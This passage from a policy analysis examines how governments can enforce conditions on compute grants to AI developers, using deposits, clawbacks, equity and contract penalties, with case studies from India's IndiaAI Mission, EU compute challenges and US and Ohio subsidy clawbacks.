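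The state is in the producer's position because it can't recover the GPU-hours. But unlike a cancelled order, which both sides can see, a breach may stay hidden. With p at 0.3, a $20 million deposit costs a developer that breaches $6 million in expectation, the same as a repayment clause, but the state can actually collect the deposit. A deposit can also make up a shortfall in the threat to refuse future compute. If p is 0.4, that threat is worth $32 million against the start-up, and a $20 million deposit adds the missing $8 million.

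A start-up with $20 million in cash to lock away could have bought the compute itself, so a cash deposit would defeat the purpose of the grant. The founders could pledge shares instead, in the following way:

1. When they sign the contract, the founders transfer some of their shares to a trustee, such as a bank, that answers to neither side.
2. The trustee returns a third of the shares when the developer publishes its weights, and the rest over five years as the developer passes inspections.
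3. If the state alleges a breach, the trustee keeps the remaining shares until an arbitrator with technical knowledge has heard both sides.
4. If the arbitrator finds a serious breach, the founders lose the shares. For a minor one, they lose a few or get time to correct it.

A deposit of shares gains value if the model succeeds, so it grows along with the developer's temptation to breach the conditions. Compute credits could also serve as a deposit, but they are worth little to a developer that no longer needs the compute.

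A large developer could easily post cash, but it would have to post the full $1.67 billion that deterrence requires at a p of 0.3. If locking up that money costs it 2 per cent a year more than the deposit earns in interest, it would pay $33 million a year for $20 million of compute, and would do better to decline the grant.

A deposit also tempts its holder to find ways to keep it. Williamson gives three reasons why a pledge of money may not be enough to make an exchange work well, and each has a close equivalent in a compute grant. The holder may contrive a breach, as a ministry could by asking for records that it knows the developer never kept. The holder may exaggerate what it invested, as a computing centre could by pricing idle hours at the full commercial rate. And because no contract covers everything, the holder can haggle over what the contract leaves out. For example, a compute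 contract might not settle whether a compressed copy of the model counts as a new version, and a state that controls the deposit has the advantage in that dispute.

A developer can protect itself against false accusations by pledging something the state doesn't want. Williamson imagines a king who loves his two daughters equally and must give one as a hostage. He is better off sending the one his counterpart finds less attractive, because the counterpart then has less reason to invent an excuse for keeping her. Similarly, if the trustee cancels forfeited shares instead of giving them to the treasury, the ministry gains nothing from a false accusation. But it also gets no compensation for a real breach, so the state has to choose between protecting the developer and recovering its own loss.

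Williamson also discusses expert arbitration and arrangements in which both sides have something at risk. A state could promise extra GPU-hours to any developer that an arbitrator clears, which would make officials more careful about accusing developers.

### Whether the state would carry out the threat

None of this deters a developer that expects the state to back down. The economist János Kornai used the term "soft budget constraint" to describe how state-owned firms in socialist economies could overspend because they expected the government to cover their losses. Dewatripont and Maskin, in *Credit and efficiency in centralized and decentralized economies*, show how the same thing can happen without political favouritism. A lender may keep financing a bad project because it has already sunk money into it.

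Suppose a state has spent $20 million on a model, needs another $10 million to finish it, and expects the finished model to be worth $15 million to the country. If it had known this at the start, it would not have begun. But once the $20 million is spent, another $10 million buys $15 million of value, so the state pays. Dewatripont and Maskin call this kind of softness the "normal" state of affairs and ask how anyone can harden the budget constraint.

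The calculation is much the same if the developer has breached a condition. By refusing the remaining compute, the state would give up $5 million of net value and gain only better behaviour from other developers later. A state with one national champion has few other developers to deter. It may also have praised the company in public, as the European Commission did with EUROPA, or supported it for years, as India has with the start-up Sarvam.

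Developers can work this out too. If the start-up expects the state to relent half the time, its expected loss falls from $48 million to $24 million, and it goes ahead with the breach.

Dewatripont and Maskin propose spreading credit among several lenders, which lets the lenders commit to not refinancing bad projects. Entrepreneurs who know this are less likely to start such projects. For compute, a separate body with its own limited budget could decide on later allocations, since it would have less reason to rescue a project it did not choose. Dewatripont and Maskin warn that dispersed lenders overvalue short-term returns, which could be a serious drawback for training projects that take years. Choosing two developers instead of one might be simpler, because the state could move the remaining compute hours from one to the other without losing the whole programme.

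### What large developers still need from states

The largest developers now supply compute to governments as well as receiving it. The Genesis Mission, an American programme led by the Department of Energy, aims to speed up science with AI. Burt (2026) reports in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* that in July 2026 the programme had more than $5 billion in federal commitments and a consortium of over 340 partners, 157 of them private companies. Microsoft promised the programme $60 million, including $40 million in cloud computing and AI credits for researchers over three years.

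The sums grew in October, when 11 partners committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and compute credits. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, and that Anthropic and Google also contributed. Credits probably cost the companies less than their face value. Even so, withholding $20 million of compute would give the government little leverage over OpenAI when the company is supplying ten times that amount to the government's own programme. The government might also hesitate to punish a company if government researchers depend on its credits.

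Companies benefit from taking part. Wilkinson reports that large teams needed a private partner to apply for a $293 million round of Genesis funding. Burt describes a chronic disease project whose participants can use data from the health department, the environmental regulator and the National Science Foundation. A state could make access to such data depend on a developer's conduct, and developers can't always buy a substitute.

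Electricity may give the state much more leverage. *NVIDIA Eyes $250B Guarantee for OpenAI Lease* (Smith, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that in July 2026 OpenAI was in advanced talks to lease a data centre campus at a former uranium enrichment site in southern Ohio, where the government controlled the power supply. Anthropic, Microsoft and Google had each approached Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who was helping to decide which company would get the power. The campus would need roughly 10 gigawatts and could cost more than $500 billion. Nvidia was negotiating a guarantee of about $250 billion to cover the construction debt and the lease, but the terms were unsettled and the deal could still have collapsed.

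To deter the large developer in the example at a p of 0.3, the state has to offer something worth $417 million a year more than the alternative. A 10-gigawatt campus running all year uses 87.6 million megawatt-hours, so government power would be worth an extra $417 million if it were only about $5 per megawatt-hour cheaper than what the developer could find elsewhere. It would be worth far more if the developer couldn't find 10 gigawatts elsewhere at all. A leading company could gain well over $500 million from a breach, but the value of access to this much power is roughly comparable to that gain, unlike $20 million of compute.

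A data centre is also very hard to move. Klein and Leffler describe franchisers that own the land under a franchisee's shop, so a franchisee that cheats loses both its lease and the fittings it paid for. An AI company that had filled a campus on federal land with its own chips would be in a similar position. But the terms Smith describes concern finance and electricity. The government could use this leverage to control how a tenant develops or releases its models only if it wrote such conditions into the power or lease agreements.

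The government might also find it hard to carry out a threat to cut off the tenant once the campus was running. Doing so would endanger the debt that Nvidia had guaranteed and reduce the income from power sales, which the American government shares with Japan, the funder of the power plant. The government has the most leverage while four companies still want the site. It could keep some of that leverage by allocating the power in phases, since the first phase, due in 2028, is only about 800 megawatts, less than a tenth of the total.

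## Observation: what happened after compute was granted in India and Europe

India and the European Union have given AI developers large amounts of compute with conditions attached, and some of those developers have since finished their models. There are only a few cases, and most of the Indian evidence comes from news reports that quote officials and founders but don't print the contracts.

### India: compute first, contracts later

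The IndiaAI Mission is a $1.2 billion government programme to build a domestic AI industry. It provides compute mainly by paying part of the bill when approved users rent chips (GPUs) from private cloud companies. The government told the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of parliament, that these companies had offered 14,517 GPUs at an average of ₹115 per GPU-hour, and that it would pay up to 40 per cent of eligible users' costs. By August 2026 the government had approved subsidised compute for 237 projects and chosen 20 proposals for foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that others can adapt, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026).

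Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026) explains that requests for under 5,000 GPU-hours receive automatic monthly approval, while a Program Monitoring and Evaluation Committee reviews larger requests before the start-up gets the compute.

But India released some of the compute before it had the terms in writing. According to Indian press reports in May 2026, selected start-ups had already received compute, although at least five of the twelve companies chosen by then had no formal agreement with the government.

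A start-up without a signed agreement may still have obligations, for example under an approval letter or the cloud provider's terms of service. But audit rights, penalties and claims on later versions of a model normally require a contract, and a company that already has its model has little reason to agree to them. The delay is also risky for the start-up, which doesn't know how much of the company it will owe the state. That uncertainty could put off investors, and officials could add demands that the start-up would have refused at the outset.

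### How much of the support the state gets back

Under the reported terms, 40 per cent of the support is a grant. The government recovers the other 60 per cent as a mix of equity and debt, with its equity capped at 10 per cent of the company. If it gave ₹1 billion of compute to a start-up worth ₹3 billion, it would have ₹600 million to recover. A 10 per cent stake would be worth ₹300 million, so the remaining ₹300 million would presumably have to be debt.

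The start-up owes this money whether or not it keeps its promises. The split gives the public a share of any success, but it doesn't increase what the start-up would lose by breaking a condition. To increase that loss, the contract would have to make the terms worse after a breach, for instance by turning the grant into debt as well.

Accounts of the subsidy also disagree. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* quotes an unnamed person as saying the state pays the whole compute bill for foundation models and 40 per cent for other work. This could fit the reported split if the government pays everything at first and later recovers 60 per cent.

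The figures for Sarvam, a Bengaluru start-up that is the programme's best-known recipient, suggest a lower share. Outlook Business' *Sarvam AI to Open‑Source IndiaAI Mission’s Foundational LLMs* reports that Sarvam secured the mission's largest subsidy, ₹987 million (about $11 million), for 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips over six months. If all the chips ran continuously, they would provide about 17.9 million GPU-hours, at a subsidy of ₹55 per GPU-hour. This is just under half of the average price that the government reported to parliament, although the H100 price may have been above or below that average.

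The official totals are hard to reconcile with this allocation. ANI reports 9.3 million GPU-hours for all 237 projects, about half of what Sarvam's chips alone could have supplied. The total may leave out foundation models or count hours differently.

Sarvam's promise to publish its models also came after the government had selected the company. Paras Chopra, the founder of the software company Wingify, asked why an effort subsidised by taxpayers was staying closed. Sarvam's co-founder Pratyush Kumar replied that the government was providing compute in exchange for equity. Sarvam then announced that it would release the models under permissive licences, and the head of the mission, Abhishek Singh, confirmed that government-sponsored models would be public. Outlook Business attributes Sarvam's decision to public pressure, so the decision is weak evidence that a contractual condition worked.

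The Indian government has taken longer to receive equity in Sarvam. In June 2026 the Free Press Journal, citing The Economic Times, reported that the government had received compulsorily convertible debentures, a kind of debt that must later turn into shares, in return for compute. The government expected the debentures to convert during a $300 million funding round that valued Sarvam at about $1.5 billion, and expected to hold 1 to 2 per cent of the company.

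At that valuation the stake would be worth between $15 million and $30 million, which is more than the original subsidy. That may be because the company's value has risen since the government agreed the terms, or because the stake also covers later compute. A shareholder with 1 or 2 per cent of the votes can't normally block a decision, so the government would need separate contractual rights to control how Sarvam uses its compute or its models.

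### The Token Factory dispute

In November 2026 Sarvam launched Token Factory, a service that lets businesses use several AI models and pay by the amount of text the models process and generate. The service runs on chips in India. Its catalogue includes Sarvam's own 105-billion-parameter model, Google's Gemma, and the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM, according to Business Standard's *Explained* (2026).

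The launch brought an online backlash. Sarvam had built its main model with subsidised compute and had become a symbol of India's wish to depend less on foreign AI. Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026) reported that Sarvam's other co-founder, Vivek Raghavan, had warned the same week that foreign models could make the country a "digital colony". Critics alleged that Sarvam was misusing public support. Some objected to its use of chips that taxpayers might have subsidised, and some to a national champion selling Chinese models at all.

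The founders responded to both complaints in a Bloomberg interview that appeared on 19 November in Business Standard's *Sarvam faces backlash for offering Chinese AI models on its platform* (2026). Raghavan said private money had paid for all the chips behind the service. Kumar said selling access brings in revenue, which Sarvam needs because building models is expensive. Raghavan added that customers' data would stay in India.

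Five days later, Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, called the questions about Sarvam legitimate. They thought a company with public support should answer for the capabilities the public expected it to develop. But they put more of the blame on a policy that concentrated subsidies in a few companies and gave the rest of the industry too little help.

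On 25 November S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, said that the government saw no misuse of its support. WebIndia123's *Sarvam did not misuse IndiaAI Mission support over Chinese model row* (2026) quotes him as reaching this view "based on what Sarvam has told us" and on "the experience that people have". He also gave these reasons:

- The support was for building Indian models, and Sarvam had produced the 105-billion-parameter model and a few others.
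- AI companies need a source of revenue.
- Several other start-ups had approached the ministry with similar services.
- The government uses some services of this kind itself, with open-weight models that keep its data in the country.

The government, he said, would continue to support Sarvam as it worked towards a model with a trillion parameters.

Krishnan may well have been right. Sarvam had raised $234 million in the first part of its funding round, enough to pay for a lot of chips, and anyone can download DeepSeek's weights. The press accounts contain no evidence that the subsidised chips served Token Factory's customers. But most of his reasons explain why the government was comfortable with the service, not who paid for the chips. On that point he relied at least partly on the company under suspicion. The government also had reasons to want the dispute to end quickly, because it expected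 to become a shareholder in Sarvam and was still backing the company's next model.

In these accounts, neither the critics nor the ministry cited a clause that Token Factory might have broken. Running Token Factory on separate chips would fully answer the complaint if Sarvam's only obligation was to use the subsidised chips for its own models, but not if it had also promised to promote Indian models over foreign ones. Publishing the relevant clauses would have narrowed the argument considerably and protected Sarvam from being judged by expectations it had never agreed to.

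### Records that could have settled it

IndiaAI already publishes a register, *Number of Our Users*, that lists each recipient of compute with the number and type of chips, the cloud provider, the subsidy, the project length and the date by which the recipient must start. With complete entries for Sarvam, an outsider could work out whether it was likely to have had any subsidised chips when Token Factory launched. If it had none, the allegation about chips would be very hard to sustain. But Sarvam may have had an allocation at the time for its trillion-parameter model, and the register doesn't show what recipients run on their chips.

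The cloud provider's workload logs could fill that gap. A large training run keeps many chips busy on one job for days or weeks, while a service like Token Factory handles short requests whose volume rises and falls with demand, so the provider could probably tell the two apart. But the provider is a private company and Sarvam is its customer, so the ministry would need a contractual right to the logs and some assurance that nobody had edited them.

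An auditor could also check the private chips directly. Sarvam would show its purchase or rental contracts and a list of serial numbers, and the auditor would compare that list with the provider's list of subsidised chips. The auditor would also visit the data centre to confirm that the private chips existed and were running the service.

The auditor could also check whether there were enough private servers to handle the workload. Sarvam said in a blog post that it was already serving more than 450 billion tokens a day on one DeepSeek model, or about 5.2 million a second. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads or writes. The auditor could measure how many tokens one private server handles a second and multiply by the number of servers. If the result fell well short of 5.2 million, some of the work would have to be running elsewhere. The estimate would need to account for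 Token Factory storing and reusing parts of earlier prompts, which reduces the text it has to process.

Even perfect records of the chips couldn't show whether the subsidy had indirectly helped pay for Token Factory. If the state covers part of a company's training costs, the company can spend more of its investors' money on other things. The same engineers may also work on both projects. A government that objects to this would need a condition about separate accounts or permitted business activities, and it might not want one. Krishnan's point about revenue suggests he thought the commercial service helped the model-building work.

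India could afford checks like these because it has committed most of the subsidy money to a small number of recipients. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan cite an analysis by the news site ThePrint of 304 approvals up to 8 October. Sixteen approvals for foundation-model builders made up ₹10.58 billion of the ₹12.75 billion in committed subsidies, or about 83 per cent. Spending 1 per cent of that ₹10.58 billion on monitoring would provide about ₹6.6 million, or roughly $75,000, for each of the sixteen. That should pay for an inspection of chip inventories and logs, though probably not for a full examination of a company's research.

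### What European users owe afterwards

In Europe, the public bodies that provide compute often run the machines themselves, so they don't have to ask a private company for the logs. EuroHPC JU offers access through its AI Factories, which combine AI-optimised supercomputers with technical support. It generally asks users to acknowledge the resources in related publications, contribute to events that publicise the work, and submit a report after using their allocation. Individual calls can add conditions.

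These duties are light, and they don't limit what a company does with its model. A company could meet all three and still keep its weights private and later sell them to a foreign buyer, unless its call or contract had stricter terms.

The supercomputing centres have their own rules. Under the general terms of LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, users may use the service only for the purpose LUMI granted it for (LUMI, 2026). They must publish their research results unless a contract, such as one for commercial use, provides otherwise. The project leader must report on progress if asked. LUMI can suspend or close an account without notice if it has a justified reason to suspect a breach.

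Users also remain liable after their accounts close, so LUMI could still bring a claim once training is over. But the liability covers damage and costs to LUMI. If a company breaks its promise to publish a model, LUMI probably loses very little, and most of the loss falls on the people who would have used the model. The terms contain no clawback of the value of the compute. They also leave ownership of the user's data and software with the user unless the parties agree otherwise, so LUMI gains no rights over the weights by default.

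The public record in Europe resembles the one in India. For example, the entry for EuroHPC JU's *An open source brain inspired LLM for public sector* describes a planned model of 3 to 7 billion parameters and an award of 100,000 node-hours on LUMI over 12 months from December 2025 (a node is one server containing several chips). A reader would also need the final report or the model itself to find out whether the model was released and is open.

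### The winners of the 2024 Large AI Grand Challenge

The Large AI Grand Challenge, the earlier EU competition with four winning start-ups, had a more demanding condition. According to AI4Europe's *AI-BOOST > Large AI Grand Challenge*, each winner could receive €250,000 and 2 million GPU-hours to use over 12 months. A fifth company, Multiverse Computing, later received funding and 800,000 hours on another machine.

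According to CORDIS's *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced*, all five had to develop a model with at least 30 billion parameters within the 12 months. Afterwards they had to release it openly for non-commercial use or publish their findings. The results differ a good deal between the two winners with a traceable output:

| Winner | Field of work | Published output |
|---|---|---|
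| Tilde (Latvia) | Translation and chatbots | Open model with 30 billion parameters |
| Lingua Custodia, now Dragon LLM (France) | Language technology for finance | Early model with 3 billion parameters |
| Unbabel (Portugal) | Translation | Not established |
| Textgain (Belgium) | Analysis of hate speech | Not established |
| Multiverse Computing (Spain) | More efficient language models | Not established |

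Tilde clearly met the condition. Its model, TildeOpen, covers more than 30 European languages, and Tilde credits the Grand Challenge on the model page with funding it. The CC-BY-4.0 licence lets anyone use the model commercially as long as they give credit, which is more than the contest required. It is therefore hard to say how much the condition achieved, since a company that chose a freer licence than it had to might well have published the model without any obligation.

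The timing suggests that Tilde was not publishing to earn more compute either. In its development notes, Tilde (2025) announced another 140,000 GPU-hours on LUMI in May 2025 and 1.2 million on JUPITER, a newer and faster European machine, in June. It did not release TildeOpen until September, according to its own announcement. The public bodies had promised additional compute equal to more than half the original grant before they could know whether Tilde would release the model as promised. Making part of the new allocation depend on the release would have given them a simple way to enforce that promise.

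Lingua Custodia's case is less clear. The company changed its name to Dragon LLM and trained a model with a new design on the supercomputers Leonardo and JUPITER, according to Paperjam's *Dragon LLM unveils a frugal European AI*. The model it published, described in its *Dragon 3B Base alpha*, has 3 billion parameters, a tenth of the contest's minimum of 30 billion. The company planned to follow it with fully trained versions of 3 and 7 billion parameters, also far below the minimum.

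Dragon LLM has also released two finance models with 8 billion parameters each. But *Announcing the LLM Open Finance models* attributes them to a separate initiative under France 2030, a national investment programme, so they don't count towards the European prize.

This may not be a breach. The rules allowed developers to publish research findings instead of releasing a model, and Dragon LLM's blog post about its design might count as that. The company may also have trained a larger model and kept it private, or agreed a change of plan with the organisers. A smaller model that performs well may be more useful to the public than a mediocre large one. But if the organisers accepted a change, publishing the decision and the reasons for it would show other applicants whether the minimum size was a real requirement.

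The European Commission's *Commission supports breakthrough European AI architecture developed on EuroHPC supercomputers* praised Dragon as proof of Europe's ability to build efficient AI. The company had also received time on JUPITER, which was not part of the original prize. Officials may have judged the research a success, but a company that had expected strict enforcement of the 30-billion minimum would probably expect looser enforcement after seeing this.

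It is unclear what, if anything, the other three winners published under their awards. An inspector would need to look for both research papers and models, since either could satisfy the condition, and then confirm that the work resulted from the prize. Unbabel has since been sold, so the inspector would also need to check its buyer's papers and models.

It is also unclear who was responsible for following up. AI-BOOST, the EU-funded project that organised the contest, counted the challenge as completed in its *Periodic Reporting for period 1* on CORDIS, which covers work up to August 2024. The winners had been announced only that June and still had most of their 12 months left. The project, which used half of its total prize budget on this contest, described its job as running competitions and awarding prizes. An organiser can meet those goals by choosing good winners, even if nobody later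 checks what they deliver.

AI4Europe's summary of the call mentions no penalty for a winner that fails to publish, though the full rules or the prize agreements may contain one. The most obvious sanction for a company that has already used its compute hours and received its €250,000 would be to make it repay the prize, but that would recover only the cash unless the agreement also set a price for the compute.

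### EUROPA's duty to publish

The 2026 Frontier AI Grand Challenge, which gave the EUROPA consortium up to 2.5 per cent of EuroHPC's capacity for a year, is stricter about openness. Cineca lists open weights and an open architecture among the requirements, and the published terms don't offer research findings as an alternative. Applicants also had to commit to broad community access to the model, according to the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Call for SMEs to Join the Frontier AI Grand Challenge*.

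The Commission used softer language in its call for proposals. The European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) states that it "is expected to deliver open models" for public authorities, scientists and businesses across Europe. Neither this call nor the Commission's announcement of the winner names a licence or release date, or specifies whether EUROPA must publish its best version or could release an earlier one. EUROPA could also publish the weights without the training data, which would let people run the model but make it harder to check how EUROPA built it.

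The public announcements don't include a penalty either. Cineca's announcement refers applicants to a separate Guide for Applicants, and a penalty could be in that guide or in the winner's agreement. A company deciding whether to publish will look at those documents, so we can infer little about the company's incentives from a press release that omits a penalty. But outsiders can't judge from the announcements whether the Commission could enforce the promise.

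EUROPA may become the most informative of these cases, because it has to produce a much larger model than the 2024 winners. But no recipient in either programme is a frontier developer, meaning one of the few companies that build the most capable models. The 2024 contest admitted only small and medium-sized companies, and the foundation-model builders in the Indian reports are mostly start-ups. Sarvam comes closest to having a real alternative to state compute, since it says it runs a large commercial service on private chips, but it still uses state support for its next big model. A company that could pay for all its own training might respond very differently to the same conditions.

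EUROPA won its prize in June 2026, so it probably has much of its year of compute left. If the contract doesn't already include a licence, a release date and a definition of the final model, the Commission can ask the consortium to agree to them while it still needs the compute. The Commission could also withhold the last part of the allocation until the consortium has deposited a working copy of the weights with a third party, which would publish them if the consortium missed the release date.

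## Case records: clawbacks, contract penalties and equity

The public announcements of India's and Europe's compute grants don't include a clawback. But governments have used clawbacks for decades in other subsidy contracts, mostly to make companies build factories, keep them open and hire people. The records of those contracts show how much governments recovered when companies fell short.

### How a clawback works

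A clawback lets the state reclaim something after a specified event, called the trigger. Under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that funds semiconductor production in the United States, the trigger is often a missed deadline. According to *Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, each project has a "clawback date" by which the company must finish it. If the company misses that date, the Department of Commerce may demand back money it has already paid. Each milestone also has a due date, but a company that misses one loses only the payment for that milestone.

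A compute contract could use an equally plain trigger, such as failing to publish the final weights by 1 March. A trigger such as "irresponsible use of the model" would leave much more to argue about.

The state then notifies the company and usually gives it time to put things right. EuroHPC Joint Undertaking's *Hosting Agreement* (2023), a draft contract for the computing centres that run its supercomputers, sets out this procedure in detail. It binds the centres and not the AI developers that use them, but a compute grant could copy the steps:

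1. The undertaking formally asks the centre to fix the breach or explain it, and the centre has 10 days to respond.
2. If the centre doesn't respond, the undertaking sends a second notice listing the measures it intends to take, and the centre gets another 10 days.
3. Before reducing or recovering any money, the undertaking states the amount and its reasons, and the centre has 10 days to object.
4. If the centre leaves a serious breach unremedied for 60 days after written notice, the undertaking may end the contract.

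The 60-day wait does not apply to a breach that nobody can remedy. A compute contract would need the same exception, because a developer that has sold its model weights abroad can't remedy that breach.

The simplest way to set what a company owes is to require full repayment. EIT AI Community's *AI Challenge 2025* (2025), the draft rules of an EU-backed contest with €10,000 prizes, lets the organisers recover everything they paid if a winner gave false information, was ineligible or seriously breached the rules. The organisers can also audit winners and request data for five years.

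That works for a cash prize, but a compute contract also has to set a price per GPU-hour before anyone has a reason to dispute it. The 2 million GPU-hours offered to each winner of the EU's Large AI Grand Challenge would be worth €2 million at €1 an hour and €6 million at €3.

The state can then collect by demanding payment, suing, or deducting the sum from money it still owes the company. If the company is insolvent, the state has to claim alongside its other creditors. Lenders with security over particular assets generally get paid from those assets first. The costs of the insolvency and certain priority debts, such as some unpaid wages, come next. Ordinary creditors share what remains, and shareholders come last. A clawback claim is normally an ordinary debt unless the state took security or a law gives it priority.

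Suppose the start-up in the $20 million example fails and its assets sell for $10 million. A bank with security over them first takes the $6 million that the start-up owes it. If the ordinary creditors have claims of $40 million, including the state's $20 million, they share the remaining $4 million and the state gets $2 million, before insolvency costs.

Governments often lose public money when a company they funded goes bankrupt. American taxpayers lost nearly $320 million when the battery recycler Ascend Elements filed for bankruptcy in April 2026, according to Varney (2026) in *When Uncle Sam Turns Venture Capitalist, What Could Go Wrong?* A state could ask for security over a developer's chips or bank accounts when it signs the contract, but private lenders usually want the same security.

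### Cash, revenue, shares and rights in the model

Cash is easiest to recover while the recipient still has it. In August 2025 Commerce cancelled a $7.4 billion award to Natcast, a nonprofit that was setting up a national semiconductor research centre. Commerce argued that federal law had never allowed the government to create Natcast, and did not cite a breach. According to GAO, Commerce reclaimed most of what it had paid, but $64.1 million had already gone to third parties for expenses such as leases. The government likewise cannot take back GPU-hours that a developer has already used.

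A revenue share gives the state a percentage of what the company earns, whether or not there has been a breach. Commerce had negotiated profit-sharing terms for 27 of the 40 CHIPS projects it had funded by July 2025. According to GAO, these terms were meant less to make money than to give applicants a reason to forecast honestly. A company that understated its expected profits to get a bigger grant might later have to hand over part of the difference. A compute contract could use a revenue share as a sanction by starting with a low percentage and raising it after a breach. The state would then need reliable accounts showing which revenue came from the model.

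Shares can be easier to collect from a start-up than cash, because a company can issue new shares even when it has no cash. Suppose the start-up in the example is worth $300 million to its investors, although its assets would fetch only $30 million. If the chance of a sanction is 0.3, deterring its $40 million breach takes a loss of about $133 million. The company could impose that loss on its existing shareholders by giving the state new shares amounting to 44 per cent of the business. This assumes that the company is still worth $300 million after the breach is discovered, which may be optimistic.

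The contract could give the state rights in the model in different ways. The state could own the weights and license them to the developer, with the right to end the licence after a breach. The developer could instead own the weights, with ownership passing to the state only if the developer breaks a condition. Or the state could have its own licence to run the model, either from the start or after a breach.

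Ending the developer's licence makes further use unlawful, but the weights remain on the developer's disks and keep working. The state still has to find out who is running them, prove it and get a court to stop it. A court order has limited reach over a company abroad that received a copy and never signed the contract. It is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights, since a training program produces them rather than a human author. If it doesn't, the state may have to rely on contract and trade-secret law, and trade-secret protection ends once the weights are published.

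Ending the licence is an even weaker remedy once a model has been openly published. The CC-BY-4.0 licence that Tilde chose for its model is irrevocable for anyone who follows its terms. If a developer published a model under that licence and later broke another condition, ending the developer's rights wouldn't affect people who had already downloaded the model.

Transferring ownership has much the same weakness, but it lets the state sell or license the model to others and may make it harder for the developer to raise money on the model. A state licence is more useful when the aim is public access. If the state already has working files and the right to run them, it can keep using the model without the developer's cooperation. But a licence doesn't stop the developer from using the model in ways the contract forbids.

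### How large a contractual penalty can be

Courts in England and the United States will not enforce every sum that a contract sets for a breach. The leading English case is *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Makdessi*, which the UK Supreme Court decided in 2015. Talal El Makdessi had sold a controlling stake in an advertising group and promised not to compete with it. Under the contract, if he broke that promise, he would lose the remaining instalments of the price and the buyer could acquire his other shares at a reduced price. He broke it, and the court upheld both terms.

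Under the test in that case, a clause is a penalty if it imposes a detriment out of all proportion to the innocent party's legitimate interest in having the promise kept. That interest can go beyond compensation, but it does not include simply punishing the other side. In a case decided alongside *Makdessi*, the court upheld an £85 charge for overstaying in a car park because the charge helped the operator manage the spaces, even though the operator had not suffered a matching loss. If a clause fails the test, the court won't enforce it, and the innocent party can claim only the damages it can prove.

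The American rule is tied more closely to loss. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* is a non-binding summary of American contract law that courts often follow. Its section 356 allows the parties to fix damages in advance if the amount is reasonable given the expected or actual loss and the difficulty of proving that loss. An unreasonably large sum is an unenforceable penalty.

A requirement to repay the $20 million grant would probably pass either test, since it only returns what the state gave. The deterrent sums calculated earlier, $133 million for the start-up and $1.67 billion for the large developer, are much more likely to fail. They come from dividing the developer's gain by the chance of a sanction, so they aren't estimates of the state's loss. An American court that saw this calculation in the ministry's files might well treat it as proof of a penalty.

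The state has a better argument in England, especially for a condition such as access for safety inspectors. It could argue that the inspections protect the public from risks much larger than the $20 million price of the compute, so that price is the wrong comparison. English judges are also more reluctant to interfere when both sides had good lawyers and similar bargaining power, which is more likely with a large developer than a small start-up. Even so, the ministry would have to explain why its interest justified a sum 83 times the grant. A clause that charged the same amount for a late report would be very hard to defend.

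The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking draft is far more cautious. A centre that is seriously or repeatedly late in meeting its obligations can owe 20 per cent of the cost of a computing hour for each hour of the breach, up to €1 million a year. If an hour cost €500, a 30-day breach would cost the centre €72,000 and a year-long breach €876,000, which is still below the cap. The draft calls the sum "not a penalty" but a reasonable estimate of the damage. That wording helps to show what the parties intended, but a court applying English or American law can still look at the amount.

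The draft also caps the centre's total liability at the remaining value of the supercomputer, except for gross negligence, wilful misconduct or claims by outsiders. A compute contract could likewise cap what an honest developer can owe and remove the cap for a deliberate breach.

The contract could instead make the higher sum part of the price, by charging the full commercial rate plus a royalty and waiving both for as long as the developer meets its conditions. The English penalty rule covers only sums due because of a breach, and several of the judges in *Makdessi* saw the disputed terms as part of the price of the company. A court may still apply the rule to a price that is obviously a disguised penalty. For sums as large as $1.67 billion, a fine set by legislation is probably safer, because the rule doesn't apply to statutory fines.

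### General Motors at Lordstown

Between 2009 and 2016, General Motors received $60.3 million in Ohio tax credits for its car plant at Lordstown. In return, GM promised to operate the plant through 2028 and to keep 3,700 jobs through 2040, according to the Ohio Attorney General's *Yost Demands General Motors Pay Back $60 Million*. GM closed the plant in 2019.

The breach was obvious, and GM could afford to pay. The state's development officials recommended recovering all the money, while GM asked Ohio to forgive all or much of it. In September 2020 the state's tax credit authority ordered GM to repay $28 million, or 46 per cent of the money, and to spend another $12 million on training, community programmes and infrastructure in the area. ProPublica's *Ohio Just Ordered GM to Repay $28 Million in Tax Breaks* reports that GM agreed to these terms. Greg LeRoy, who runs the subsidy watchdog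 Good Jobs First, told ProPublica that this was the biggest clawback his group knew of in the country.

A partial repayment can be fair when a company has kept a promise for part of the agreed time. GM ran the plant for almost 11 of the 20 years from 2009 to the end of 2028, so about 46 per cent of the operating period was left when the plant closed. That matches the share GM had to repay, although the authority may have reached its figure in some other way. The jobs promise was due to last another 12 years after 2028, which would justify a larger repayment.

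On the same day, the authority awarded a new tax credit worth an estimated $13.8 million to a battery plant that GM was building nearby with LG Chem. LeRoy argued that this would offset GM's $12 million of community spending, according to The Business Journal's *Incentives Watchdog Says GM Should Pay More*. Subtracting the whole credit from the $40 million gives GM a net cost of about $26 million, but the credit wasn't simply a refund, because it was for new jobs and LG Chem shared in the project.

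Even full repayment would have been small compared with what GM gained from closing the plant. Bricker Graydon's *Ohio Attorney General pushes for GM to repay $60M in tax incentives* reports that Dave Yost, Ohio's attorney general, put it at 1 per cent of GM's savings from the closure in 2019, which implies savings of about $6 billion. Yost was arguing for a full refund and may have overstated the savings, but even a tenth of that figure would be ten times the subsidy. The clawback returned some public money, but it could hardly have kept the plant open.

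### Foxconn in Wisconsin

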